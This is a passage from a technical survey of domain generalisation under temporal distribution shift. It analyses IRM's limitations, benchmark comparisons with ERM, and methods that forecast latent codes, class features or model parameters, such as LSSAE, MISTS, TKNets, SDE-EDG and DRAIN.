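IRM depends on having enough varied domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with two sets of hidden features: invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every domain, and d_e unstable dimensions, whose relation to the label varies between domains. If the observed data are a linear function of these features and there are more than d_e training domains, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor. With d_e domains or fewer, it relies on unstable features, even with unlimited data from each domain. If each year is treated as one domain, ten years of data would be too few for ten unstable dimensions. Using overlapping windows does not help much, since they only recombine the same ten years.

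For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can score almost perfectly on IRM's penalised objective and still behave like ERM on data far enough from the training domains. Such a predictor is nearly identical to the best invariant predictor on the training data, but its accuracy falls almost to zero where the unstable relations have reversed. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this predictor, but nothing in the training objective excludes it. The problem arises when future data move away from past data, which is when invariance is supposed to help.

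Kamath and colleagues found that the practical form of IRM can fail even on the two-input version of coloured digits. They made shape the stronger cue. It agreed with the label 90% of the time, while colour agreed 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The table gives the predictions when shape is +1; reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction.

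| Method | Prediction, colour agrees with shape | Prediction, colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, ideal form | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM, classifier fixed at w = 1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The practical form, IRMv1, depends on colour more than ERM does because its condition is a single equation per domain, which lets errors on different inputs cancel. In the first training domain, the best predictions are 0.95 when colour and shape agree and 0.38 when they disagree. IRMv1's predictions of 0.96 and 0.29 are too high and too low respectively, but the derivative is still zero. Adding training domains does not help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them. All three predictors choose the same class for every input, so the failure affects their confidence but not their accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained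 neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

Sampling error is another problem for IRM. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains in which IRM finds the shape predictor, then changed their probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate the noise in a finite sample. After the change, only the predictor that always outputs zero met the practical constraint exactly. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

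They also examined when a relation that is stable in the training domains stays stable in other domains. Suppose a parameter θ, such as time, determines the distribution in each domain. If we assume only that the distribution varies continuously with θ, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough to ensure stability elsewhere, because the distribution can change differently outside the range they cover. If it varies analytically and inputs and outputs take finitely many values, almost any two training domains are enough for ideal IRM. An analytic function's behaviour on any short interval determines it everywhere, so this condition excludes abrupt changes such as a new law. Methods that discard unstable features therefore need an assumption about the future, just as forecasting methods do.

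### When every useful feature changes

In the turning-boundary example, 60% of inputs keep the same label through all five past periods. The best invariant predictor uses those labels and guesses on the remaining 40%, so its error is 20% in every past period. When the boundary reaches 90 degrees, another 10% of inputs change class for the first time. The predictor is wrong on all of these and on half of the 40%, so its error rises to 30%.

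CORAL and GroupDRO do no better than ERM. The inputs have the same distribution in every period, so CORAL's penalty is zero for any features and its objective reduces to that of ERM, which puts the boundary at 36 degrees. For GroupDRO, minimising the worst error rate also gives 36 degrees. All three methods therefore have an error of 30% on the next period, compared with 10% for the last-domain baseline.

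If the history is long enough for the boundary to turn 180 degrees, the invariant predictor does no better than chance. Every label is then the opposite of what it was at the start, so a feature can have the same relation to the label at both times only if it is unrelated to the label. More data from the past make the problem worse here, because each added period can rule out features that were stable across the others.

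Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, offer a way to keep some predictive power when P(Y|X) itself changes. They require only that it can be written as

P_e(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in every domain. The function ψ_e can change, but an analyst can estimate it from unlabelled inputs.

The simplest case repeats the earlier flu calculation for each kind of patient. Suppose 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have the symptoms, whatever their age, while the risk of flu at each age changes from year to year. If 52% of this year's children have the symptoms, the share with flu is (0.52 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 60%. If 24% of adults have them, the share is 20%. The symptom rates come from old labelled data, and the new data need no labels. With more classes, the method needs more effects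 of the output, such as these symptoms. The number of effects must be at least the number of classes minus one, and the way the output produces each effect must stay the same.

In simulations with two classes, Goddard and Xiang's method averaged about 95% accuracy in the new domain, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The simulations were built to satisfy the method's main assumption, that the effects of the output depend on it in the same way in every domain. Goddard and Xiang also tested the method on a laboratory device that passes light through polarisers to sensors, using it to infer the brightness of a lamp's green component. The version with neural networks outperformed all the baselines in each of three test domains.

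The method needs inputs from the new domain, so it is a form of domain adaptation and could not prepare a model for next year's data in advance. The test domains were also not ordered in time. Goddard and Xiang leave for future work the case where the relations assumed to be fixed drift slightly.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ERM with eight other methods on the seven image datasets in the DomainBed collection. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out domains.

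| Data used to choose settings | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO | ERM, coloured digits only | IRM, coloured digits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

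Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way they chose the settings. They attribute ERM's strength partly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. In every dataset except coloured digits, they expect the images to differ between domains but the correct label for a given image to stay the same. One flexible model can then fit all the domains, which favours ERM.

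IRM had a large advantage over ERM only on coloured digits, and only when the researchers chose its settings with test data. On the other six datasets, with settings chosen the same way, IRM averaged about 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Kamath and colleagues report that the original coloured-digits experiment also used test accuracy to select IRM's settings. Choosing settings with data from the training domains favours models that use colour, because colour is the better cue there. In the temporal task, holding back the latest year for validation would show the benefit of discarding a cue only if the cue had already weakened by that year.

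In DomainBed, validating on a whole held-out training domain gave worse results than validating on examples held out from every training domain, but most of the difference comes from the coloured digits dataset. Without that dataset, ERM averages about 68.7% with the first method and 69.5% with the second. DomainBed's domains are not consecutive periods, so this result gives little reason to avoid validating on the latest period when data are ordered in time.

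Wild-Time is a more direct test. The table shows Yao and colleagues' results on later periods, in percent, with AUC for hospital deaths and accuracy for the other tasks. The last column gives the best result among the thirteen methods they tested, including ERM.

| Task | ERM | CORAL-T | IRM-T | GroupDRO-T | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.1 | SWA, 84.3 |
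| Satellite images | 54.1 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 43.9 | ERM, 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 56.1 | EWC, 66.4 |
| Hospital deaths | 72.9 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 | CORAL-T, 78.0 |
| News headlines | 70.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 69.5 | Mixup, 71.2 |
| Paper titles | 45.9 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 39.1 | EWC, 50.4 |

SWA averages a network's parameters from several points in training. EWC trains on the periods in order while limiting changes to parameters that mattered for earlier periods. Mixup trains on blended pairs of examples.

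Predicting hospital deaths is the only task on which all three invariance methods beat ERM, and the evidence for that gain is weak. CORAL-T's advantage of 5.1 points is about one standard error of the difference, because ERM's score has a standard deviation of 9.0 points. With separate windows instead of overlapping ones, the three methods scored between 71.6% and 73.1%, about the same as ERM. In the worse of the two test periods, CORAL-T scored 64.8% and ERM 65.8%, although IRM-T and GroupDRO-T did better than both. It is also unclear how Yao and colleagues formed the windows, because their settings list four windows of length three for this task but the training data contain only two dated blocks.

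The losses on paper titles are much clearer. IRM-T was 10.2 points less accurate than ERM, with standard deviations of about one point. A plausible explanation is that many informative words change their associations over time. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", which was used mainly in computer security before it became common in machine learning. A method that discards such phrases has less information for choosing among 172 categories. Incremental fine-tuning and EWC, which end their training on the newest titles, both reached more than 50% accuracy.

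Clinical data provide further evidence against a general advantage. Yao and colleagues cite a 2022 study in *Scientific Reports* by Guo and others, which used the same hospital database to predict deaths, long stays, sepsis and the need for invasive ventilation. Domain generalisation and domain adaptation methods did not produce models more robust over time than ERM did.

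## Modelling change separately in the features and in the labels

A model can keep the features whose relation to the output has changed and try to follow the change. These methods describe each period with latent variables, which are unobserved variables that the model infers from the data. They learn how the latent variables changed in the past and forecast their next values. If the forecast is right, the model recovers accuracy that an invariant predictor loses by leaving those features out.

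Much of this work builds on LSSAE, the latent structure-aware sequential autoencoder that Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. In a sequential autoencoder, the codes for successive periods form a series that another network can forecast.

### How LSSAE works

LSSAE uses three codes:

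- The constant code z^c holds what identifies an example's class in any period, such as the shape of a digit. Each example has its own value, but the distribution of the values never changes.
- The changing feature code z_t^w describes how inputs look in period t, such as the angle at which the digits are rotated.
- The changing label code z_t^v describes how labels are assigned in period t.

The model assumes that the data and codes have the joint distribution

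p(z^c) Π_t p(z_t^w | z_{1:t−1}^w) p(x_t | z^c, z_t^w) p(z_t^v | z_{1:t−1}^v) p(y_t | z^c, z_t^v)

An input depends on the constant code and the feature code, and its label depends on the constant code and the label code. The two changing codes evolve independently. This assumption is doubtful for many real changes, since a recession, for example, can alter both who applies for loans and who repays them.

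To compute the probability of the data exactly, we would have to average over every possible value of the codes. LSSAE maximises a lower bound instead. For any distribution q over the codes z,

log p(x, y) ≥ E_q[log p(x, y, z) − log q(z)]

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between q and the true distribution of the codes given the data, so the bound is tight when the encoders infer the codes well. For LSSAE, each period contributes five terms:

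E_q[log p(x_t | z^c, z_t^w)]  (reconstruction)
+ E_q[log p(y_t | z^c, z_t^v)]  (classification)
− λ_1 KL(q(z^c | x_t) ‖ p(z^c))  (constant code)
− λ_2 KL(q(z_t^w | z_{1:t−1}^w, x_t) ‖ p(z_t^w | z_{1:t−1}^w))  (feature code)
− λ_3 KL(q(z_t^v | z_{1:t−1}^v, y_t) ‖ p(z_t^v | z_{1:t−1}^v))  (label code)

The reconstruction term is higher when the decoder can rebuild the input from the codes, and the classification term is the usual log loss with its sign reversed. The third term keeps the constant code close to the same standard normal distribution in every period. The last two terms compare the code that an encoder infers from period t's data with a forecast made from earlier codes. Training therefore improves the forecasts and makes the codes easier to forecast. The sum equals the lower bound when all three weights λ are 1. Qin and colleagues used weights between 0.5 and 2.

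Two recurrent networks (LSTMs) make the forecasts, each carrying a memory from one period to the next. Starting from zero, one network outputs the mean and variance of the next feature code, and the other outputs probabilities for a discrete label code.

Training was unstable at first. Qin and colleagues suspected that the changing codes were absorbing information that belonged in the constant one, so they limited how far the distribution of each changing code could move between consecutive periods:

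|q(z_t | …) − q(z_{t−1} | …)| ≤ α

with α set to 0.05 or 0.1. On rotated digits, this constraint cut the variance of test accuracy over the last five rounds of training from 3.6 to 0.4 and raised accuracy from 45.5% to 46.4%. On images from a traffic camera, the variance fell from 10.0 to 4.7 and accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.6%.

To predict a label in a future period, LSSAE takes three steps:

1. It runs the label forecast forward from zero to that period, sampling a code at each step.
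2. It encodes the new input as z^c.
3. It passes both codes to a classifier, which is a single linear layer.

LSSAE predicts without future labels or the feature code z_t^w, which matters only for its effect on training. If z_t^w records the rotation of a digit, the decoder can rebuild the image even if z^c contains no information about rotation. LSSAE thus handles covariate shift by looking for invariant features, and forecasts change only in the labels.

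Generated images suggest that the separation works to some extent. When Qin and colleagues held z^c fixed and advanced the feature code, the decoder produced the same digit at steadily larger angles, including angles beyond the training data, though the images became distorted. Varying z^c with the feature code fixed produced different digits at the same angle.

### Where LSSAE's gains came from

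Qin and colleagues trained on the first half of each timeline, used the next sixth for validation and tested on the last third. They created the versions marked "C" by adding concept shift to two synthetic datasets. The table gives average accuracy over the test periods, in percent.

| Dataset | What changes | ERM | LSSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Inputs move past a fixed curved boundary | 49.9 | 73.8 |
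| Sine | Inputs move along a fixed sine-shaped boundary | 63.0 | 71.4 |
| Rotated digits | Angle, from 0 to 180 degrees | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| Portraits (the Yearbook photos) | Appearance of the students | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Caltran: is there a car at the junction? | Light, weather and time | 66.3 | 70.6 |
| Circle-C | As Circle, and the boundary gradually moves | 34.0 | 44.8 |
| Sine-C | As Sine, and all labels reverse from period 6 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
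| PowerSupply: morning or afternoon? | Season, weather and price | 71.0 | 71.1 |

On the five datasets without added concept shift, LSSAE averages 70.3% and ERM 62.1%. On the other three, the averages are 58.9% and 55.5%.

Circle alone accounts for more than half of the gain on the first five datasets. DIVA, another autoencoder that separates class information from domain information but ignores the order of the domains, reached 67.9% on Circle. Much of LSSAE's advantage on Circle may therefore come from separating the codes rather than from modelling time. On Sine, however, DIVA scored only 52.9%. The eleven baselines all ignore the order of the periods, and they do not include last-domain training or incremental fine-tuning.

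LSSAE's advantage also shrinks as the test data gets further from the training data. On Circle, it was more than 93% accurate in each of the first four test periods but close to 50% in the last four. On digits rotated by 130 degrees, it scored 64.1% and ERM scored 56.8%, but at 180 degrees ERM was ahead, with 43.6% to LSSAE's 40.4%.

### Does the label code capture concept shift?

In the formal model, the label code z_t^v does describe concept shift. Inputs depend only on z^c and z_t^w, so a change in z_t^v alone changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). The doubts are about how LSSAE infers this code and what its classifier can do with it.

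The encoder infers z_t^v from the labels alone, and Qin and colleagues describe the code as holding information such as the proportion of each class. In the turning-boundary example, half of the inputs belong to each class in every period, however far the boundary has turned, so the labels contain no information about the change. In the flu example, the labels are enough to show that flu is more common in winter. An encoder that receives only labels is therefore better suited to label shift than to a turning boundary.

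The label code could still work as a counter, giving the classifier a learned version of the date. The forecasting network advances one step per period, so it can produce a different code each time even if the labels look the same, and the classifier can learn what each code means.

Even so, the form of the classifier limits what it can do with this information. If the linear layer receives the two codes side by side, the score for class k is

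a_k · z^c + b_k · z_t^v + constant

The middle term is the same for every example in a period, so it makes a class more or less likely for all of them. This is the correction that label shift requires. In the flu example, going from summer to winter multiplies the odds of flu by about 12.7 for every patient, whatever their symptoms. The same term can represent some concept shifts, such as a recession that doubles every applicant's odds of default. But it cannot raise renters' default rate from 11% to 17% while leaving owners' at 3.6%, as happened in the earlier example of unrecorded income.

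A changing offset cannot rotate a boundary either. With two classes, the classifier predicts class 1 when s(x) + b_t > 0, where s(x) is a fixed function of the input and b_t is the offset for period t. Raising b_t can move inputs from class 0 to class 1 but not the other way. An 18-degree rotation moves 5% of the inputs from class 0 to class 1 and another 5% from class 1 to class 0. Over two consecutive periods, the error rates of a fixed predictor therefore add up to at least 10%, and those of a classifier with a changing offset to at least 5%. Letting z_t^v change the weights on z^c would remove this limit, but a more powerful encoder for z^c would not, because the encoder is the same in every period.

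During training, the label encoder receives each example's own label, so the code could simply pass the answer to the classifier. The KL term discourages this. If two classes are equally common, copying the label adds 1 bit per example to the loss through the KL term, at the weight that Qin and colleagues used. For a classifier that would otherwise guess, it lowers the classification loss by at most 1 bit.

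The experiments on concept shift give little support to the stronger claim. LSSAE beat ERM by 10.8 points on Circle-C, but by 23.9 points on the original Circle, where the boundary does not move. Its accuracy on Circle-C was only 44.8%, and because the problem has two classes, reversing every prediction would have given 55.2%.

On Sine-C, the labels reversed after the first five training periods and stayed reversed for seven more and throughout the test, so a model could have adapted by ignoring the first five. LSSAE scored 10.6 points lower than on Sine, whereas ERM scored only 1.5 lower. ERM was probably hardly affected because each period covers a different stretch of the curve, so the reversed labels rarely contradict earlier labels for similar inputs. Qin and colleagues attribute LSSAE's failure to the lack of a continuous pattern in an abrupt change. They suggest learning the pattern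 only from a recent window, but don't say how to choose its length.

Only the PowerSupply experiment tests removing the label code. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.7%, a small drop compared with the standard deviation of about 1.4 points in a single period. Replacing the forecast of the code with a fixed uniform distribution gave 71.0%, so forecasting added 0.1 points. The dataset's hourly records are labelled morning or afternoon, so the two classes should be about equally common in every period, and there is little change in proportions for the code to record.

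### Giving the classifier the changing features

LSSAE predicts from constant features and a label code, so it discards any information the changing features could add. In *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a model needs both kinds of feature. They prove that, in a linear model, some classifier using both has a lower risk in each period than the best classifier using only constant features.

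However, the better classifier can differ from period to period. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and two features each equal the label plus independent standard normal noise. Using one feature gives 84% accuracy, and using their sum gives 92%. If the second feature's relation to the label reverses in the next period, the sum is no better than a guess, while the first feature still gives 84%. The theorem establishes that a better classifier exists, but finding it in advance requires correctly forecasting how the second feature will relate to the label.

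Xie and colleagues' method, MISTS (mutual information-based sequential autoencoders), passes both feature codes to a classifier w_t that changes over time. A recurrent network forecasts w_t much as LSSAE forecasts its label code, and the encoder for w_t still receives only labels. For a future example, the model infers the changing features from the input and takes the classifier from the forecast.

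MISTS also adds information constraints. In LSSAE, the changing code can hold constant information as well, since duplicating it does not harm the reconstruction. With z_t for the changing feature code, MISTS adds this reward to the training bound:

β [I(z^c; x_t) + I(z_t; x_t) − I(z_t; z^c)]

The first two terms reward codes that are informative about the input, and the last penalises any overlap between them.

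On seven datasets, MISTS averaged 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for LSSAE and 62.3% for ERM. Its largest advantage over LSSAE was on Sine, where it scored 78.2% against 68.4%. On Sine-C it reached 70.1%, above LSSAE's 63.6% but below the 71.0% of DRAIN, which forecasts network parameters. Among the real datasets, MISTS beat ERM by 9.0 points on Caltran, but by only 1.3 on Portraits and 0.6 on the power data. LSSAE scored 63.5% on Circle in these experiments, lower than the 73.8% that Qin and colleagues had reported.

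Xie and colleagues removed parts of the method on rotated digits:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full MISTS | 47.5 |
| Without changing features | 45.7 |
| Without changing features or information constraints | 44.3 |
| Without the changing classifier | 42.1 |
| Without constant features | 10.2 |
| ERM | 41.6 |

The changing classifier matters much more than the changing features that motivated the method. The labels do not show how far the digits have turned, so this is evidence that a code inferred from labels can do more than track class proportions. Xie and colleagues describe the forecasting network as generating a linear classifier for each period. If the classifier's weights on the features change, the offset limit of LSSAE does not apply. Without the changing features, the information constraints added 1.4 points, with standard deviations of more than one point. No version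 removed the constraints and kept both kinds of feature, so the constraints' effect on the full method is unknown.

### Forecasting the features of each class

Some methods track where each class lies in feature space instead of using a label code. TKNets (temporal Koopman networks), from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, forecast the average features of each class in the next period and assign a new example to the class with the nearest average.

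The method uses an idea that the mathematician B. O. Koopman published in 1931: a nonlinear law can become linear when we describe a system by suitable functions of its state. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, a and b, which change as follows:

a_{t+1} = a_t / 2
b_{t+1} = b_t + a_t²

The square makes this law nonlinear. If we track a² as well as a and b, each next value is a linear combination of the current three, because the next value of a² is a_t²/4. The Koopman operator is the linear map that advances such functions by one step. Three functions are enough here, but a general system may need infinitely many, so a network of limited size can only approximate the operator.

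TKNets learns the functions and the operator K together, using pairs of consecutive periods:

1. Encode labelled examples from period i and compute the chosen functions of their features.
2. Apply K and average the results within each class. These averages are the forecasts for period i + 1.
3. Encode examples from period i + 1 without applying K, and measure the squared distance d_k from each example to the forecast for class k.
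4. Assign class k the probability exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j), and train the networks and K to give the correct classes high probabilities.

For a future period, the model applies K to the examples of the last training period. This can work for concept shift, as the turning boundary shows. The averages of the two classes lie on opposite sides of the boundary, on a line perpendicular to it. When the boundary turns 18 degrees, so does this line. If K rotates the averages by the same angle, the nearest-average rule recovers the new boundary. However, the rule has no term for class proportions, so it does not correct for label shift.

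Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested mainly on the period immediately after training. TKNets averaged 85.7% on six datasets, compared with 82.8% for LSSAE and 74.2% for last-domain training. ERM's six scores average 73.0%, although the paper gives 74.7%. TKNets beat ERM by 12.2 points on satellite images, but by 1.4 on Portraits and 2.0 on a forest dataset ordered by distance from water.

The main experiments vary the data rather than removing parts of the method. With only seven domains of rotated digits, TKNets had no advantage over ERM (81.1% against 81.3%), but with eleven it reached 88.1% against 79.7%. Its lead over ERM was 2.5 points when the domains were 3 degrees apart and 31 points when they were 20 degrees apart. When tested on several future periods, TKNets was still 72.2% accurate four periods ahead, while ERM had fallen to 41.0%. The digits rotate by a constant angle from one domain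 to the next, which suits a linear law.

### Continuous paths through feature space

Applying K once advances the features by one whole period, so TKNets cannot directly handle a date between periods or records at irregular intervals. Zeng, Shui and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Trajectory Learning for Limited Timestamps under Distribution Shift over Time*, let the features of each class move continuously. Their method, SDE-EDG, uses stochastic differential equations, which describe a path with a predictable direction and random disturbances. Over a short time Δ, the features z of an example from class k change by approximately

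f_k(z, t) Δ + g_k(z, t) √Δ ε

where ε is standard normal noise. One network learns the direction f_k and another the size of the noise g_k. A further network forecasts the class proportions P(Y = k|t), and Bayes' rule combines the two forecasts:

P(Y = k | z, t) ∝ p(z | Y = k, t) P(Y = k | t)

SDE-EDG therefore models both factors of P(Y) P(X|Y) and can represent label shift as well as changes within each class.

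The datasets contain only about 20 to 35 periods and rarely follow the same individual from one period to the next, so SDE-EDG creates its own paths. It pairs each example with the nearest example of the same class in the next period and generates artificial examples at random points on the line between them. The training objective adds a term, with weight α, that measures how probable these paths are under the equations.

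This pairing can underestimate movement. Suppose the members of a class are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and all move up by 1. An old example at 5 is paired with the nearest new one, at about 5, although its true successor is at 6. Only the examples near the lower end appear to move. The encoder may learn features that reduce this problem, but the method does not check the pairs against real trajectories.

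Across eight datasets, SDE-EDG averaged 75.4%, LSSAE 65.4% and ordinary training (ERM) 62.3%. About two thirds of SDE-EDG's gain over ERM came from two synthetic datasets. On the four real ones (Portraits, Caltran, PowerSupply and eye photographs ordered by the patient's age), SDE-EDG averaged 74.8%, while LSSAE's more elaborate model averaged 70.8%, the same as ERM.

Zeng, Shui and colleagues varied α on two datasets. Setting it to zero, which removes the path term, gave the worst results on both. The best value was 1 for rotated digits and 10 for PowerSupply. Accuracy on rotated digits also rose when the training domains were closer together, from 44.8% at 20 degrees apart to 52.6% at 10 degrees and 54.4% at 5. As with the other methods, accuracy fell as the test data got further in time from the training data. On Sine, it was 99.0% in the first test period but below 45% in the last two,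 where ERM's accuracy was about 50%.

The most direct tests of concept shift are two versions of the turning boundary. In both, the inputs always come from the same normal distribution, and the boundary turns 12 degrees per period. Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested on the next period, while Zeng, Shui and colleagues trained on periods up to 22 and tested on periods 26 to 30. The second study has no last-domain baseline, but we can calculate one if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the centre. A boundary learned from period 22 would be 48 to 96 degrees out of date in the test periods, which gives an average error of 72/180 = 40%.

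| Method | Next period (%) | Four to eight periods ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| Last-domain | 94.1 | About 60 (calculated) |
| LSSAE | 91.7 | 48.7 |
| TKNets | 95.0 | Not tested |
| SDE-EDG | Not tested | 97.7 |

Forecasting the change one period ahead gains almost nothing, because a boundary that is 12 degrees out of date misclassifies only about 7% of inputs. TKNets beat the last-domain baseline by less than one point. Further ahead, SDE-EDG's result is strong evidence that a model can forecast a concept shift when the change follows a constant law. LSSAE did worse than ERM at that distance, as expected if its label code supplies only an offset. Its 91.7% accuracy on the next period is harder to explain, because an offset cannot follow a rotating boundary. The two studies may have used different versions of the classifier.

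SDE-EDG is an example of a generative classifier, which models what each class looks like and then applies Bayes' rule. The same approach is possible for domains with no time order, such as hospitals. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) represents each class by a mixture of several normal distributions, so that one class can have different typical appearances in different domains. With π_km as the weight of component m in class k, the class has the density

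p(z | Y = k) = Σ_m π_km N(z; μ_km, Σ_km)

This keeps variation that an invariant representation would remove, but it does not forecast how the data will change. For the turning boundary, mixtures fitted to five past periods would reproduce the pooled relation between inputs and labels, and so would give the same 36-degree boundary as ERM.

### Separating causes from accidental associations

A forecast can also be accurate for the wrong reason. He, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example from Caltran in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*. Most of the camera's images with cars were taken in the daytime, and most of those without cars in the evening or at night. A model can therefore learn to predict "car" when the image is bright. They found that LSSAE focused less on the vehicles than their own method, SYNC (static-dynamic causal representation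 learning), did.

SYNC divides both the constant and the changing features into causal ones, which affect the label, and spurious ones, which are only associated with it. All four groups generate the input. The label depends on the two causal groups and on a drift factor, which lets the effect of the causal features change over time. Changes in the causal features can produce covariate shift, and the drift factor produces concept shift.

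The training objective combines a bound like LSSAE's with a penalty on mutual information between the constant and changing codes, as in MISTS. Other terms favour features that stay similar among examples of the same class, both within a period and across periods, and learned masks select these features as the causal ones. He et al. prove that, under their model, these objectives can yield the best causal predictor for each period, and they report better accuracy than earlier methods on synthetic and real data.

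The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model allows no unobserved influences beyond its listed factors and independent noise. This assumption fails for the lender who never recorded income, and the drift factor could then represent a change in who applies as a change in how people repay. The model also assumes that the causal features produce the label, but in medical diagnosis the label (the disease) often produces the features (the symptoms).

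He and colleagues also assume faithfulness, which means every independence in the data reflects the causal structure and none arises because two effects happen to cancel. Given the true causal features and the drift factor, the spurious features then provide no further information about the label. But a model must infer the causal features from the image alone. If a car is hard to make out, the brightness of the scene can still improve the guess, so discarding it may reduce accuracy as long as brightness remains associated with the label.

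Similarity within a class also does not prove that a feature is causal. If nearly all cars in every training period appear by day, brightness is as consistent across the images with cars as vehicle shape. Finding out which feature is causal requires images that break the association between cars and daylight, such as busy junctions at night and empty ones at noon.

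## Forecasting the parameters of a future model

Another option is to forecast the model's parameters. Fitting the model to each past period gives a sequence θ_1, …, θ_T, and a second network can learn how the parameters change and predict θ_{T+1}. For the turning boundary, θ is a single angle, so the forecast is easy. A neural network has thousands or millions of parameters, and forecasting them raises a problem that does not arise with a single angle.

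### One function, many sets of parameters

Many different sets of parameters give a neural network the same function. Take a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, w_1 x) + max(0, w_2 x)

The network computes |x| with (w_1, w_2) = (1, −1) and also with (−1, 1), because swapping the units does not change their sum. Suppose the right function is always |x|, but separate training runs for periods 1 and 2 end at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A straight line through these points reaches (−3, 3) in period 3, where the network computes 3|x| instead of |x|. Halfway between periods 1 and 2, the line passes through (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input.

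A layer of 50 hidden units can be reordered in about 3 × 10^64 ways without changing the function the network computes. If the units are ReLUs, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. The parameters of separately trained networks can therefore change arbitrarily from one network to the next, even when the data change in a regular way.

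The theory behind these methods mostly assumes this problem away. Cai, Bai and colleagues start from a rule f for how the best predictor changes over time. By the chain rule,

J(θ) dθ/dt = f

where J(θ) records how each output responds to each parameter. They assume that J is invertible, so that f determines dθ/dt. In a ReLU network, however, some changes of parameters leave every output the same, so J has no inverse. *Continuous Domain Generalization* uses a pseudoinverse instead, which picks the smallest parameter change that produces the required change in the function. That gives a direction of movement from any starting point. But the paper then asserts that the relation P(Y|X) uniquely determines θ, which the |x| example contradicts.

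The practical remedy is to train the parameters of all periods together and penalise paths that are hard to predict. In the example, such a penalty favours (1, −1) in both periods. Starting each period's training from the previous period's parameters has a similar effect. However, both remedies partly create the smooth path, so its smoothness over past periods is weak evidence that the data follow a law.

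### Gradient interpolation

Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Training for the Future*, avoided the problem by constraining the function instead of its parameters. Their network F(x, t) takes the time as an input and outputs class scores. Ordinary training leaves the scores at T + 1 arbitrary, so gradient interpolation (GI) also requires a straight line in time, drawn from a nearby moment, to predict the label:

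loss = ℓ(F(x, t), y) + λ max over |δ| ≤ Δ: ℓ(F(x, t − δ) + δ ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t, y)

The expression inside the second loss is a first-order Taylor expansion of F around t − δ. After ordinary pretraining, the method goes through the periods in small batches. For each batch, it uses gradient ascent to search for the δ at which this linear approximation predicts worst, then updates the network to reduce the loss at that δ. To predict the next period, the user evaluates F at T + 1.

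The loss relies on scores changing almost linearly over times shorter than the window Δ. In the turning example, let the score be the sine of the angle between an input and the boundary. Linear extrapolation from one period earlier turns the boundary by 17.4 degrees instead of 18, but from five periods earlier it turns the boundary by 57.5 degrees instead of 90. A window of one period therefore hardly penalises a network that has learned the true rotation, while a window of five periods pushes the network away from that rotation. Nasery and colleagues leave Δ for the user to set, and expect the loss to help only in the near future.

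Bai and colleagues object that only GI's activation functions depend on time, which limits the changes the network can represent.

### DRAIN: a recurrent network that generates parameters

Bai and colleagues' own method, DRAIN, lets every parameter change. A recurrent network (an LSTM) carries a memory m from one period to the next and produces a code h, which a decoder turns into the parameters of a complete classifier:

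(m_s, h_s) = LSTM(m_{s−1}, Enc(θ_{s−1}))
θ_s = Dec(h_s) + λ Σ_{i=s−τ}^{s−1} θ_i

The sum adds part of the previous τ classifiers, so that the network does not forget earlier periods while it trains on the current one. Training works as follows:

1. Start the LSTM from random noise and generate θ_1.
2. Measure the classifier's loss on D_1 and update the LSTM, encoder and decoder to reduce it.
3. Feed θ_1 and the memory into the next step, generate θ_2, and train on D_2. Continue to D_T.
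4. Run one more step without data to obtain θ_{T+1}.

This approach assumes that the recurrent rule describing how the parameters changed in the past also applies to the next step. Because one decoder generates every classifier and each classifier depends on the previous one, hidden units are less likely to be reordered arbitrarily between periods than if the classifiers were trained separately.

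On two moon-shaped groups of points that rotate 18 degrees per period, DRAIN had an error of 3.2%. Removing the sum over previous classifiers raised the error to 7.1%, and removing the recurrent network, which leaves ordinary training, raised it to 22.4%.

Bai and colleagues also prove a result about uncertainty. The variance of a prediction for period T + 1 comes partly from uncertainty about θ_{T+1}, and they conclude that

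variance of DRAIN < variance of incremental fine-tuning ≤ variance of ERM

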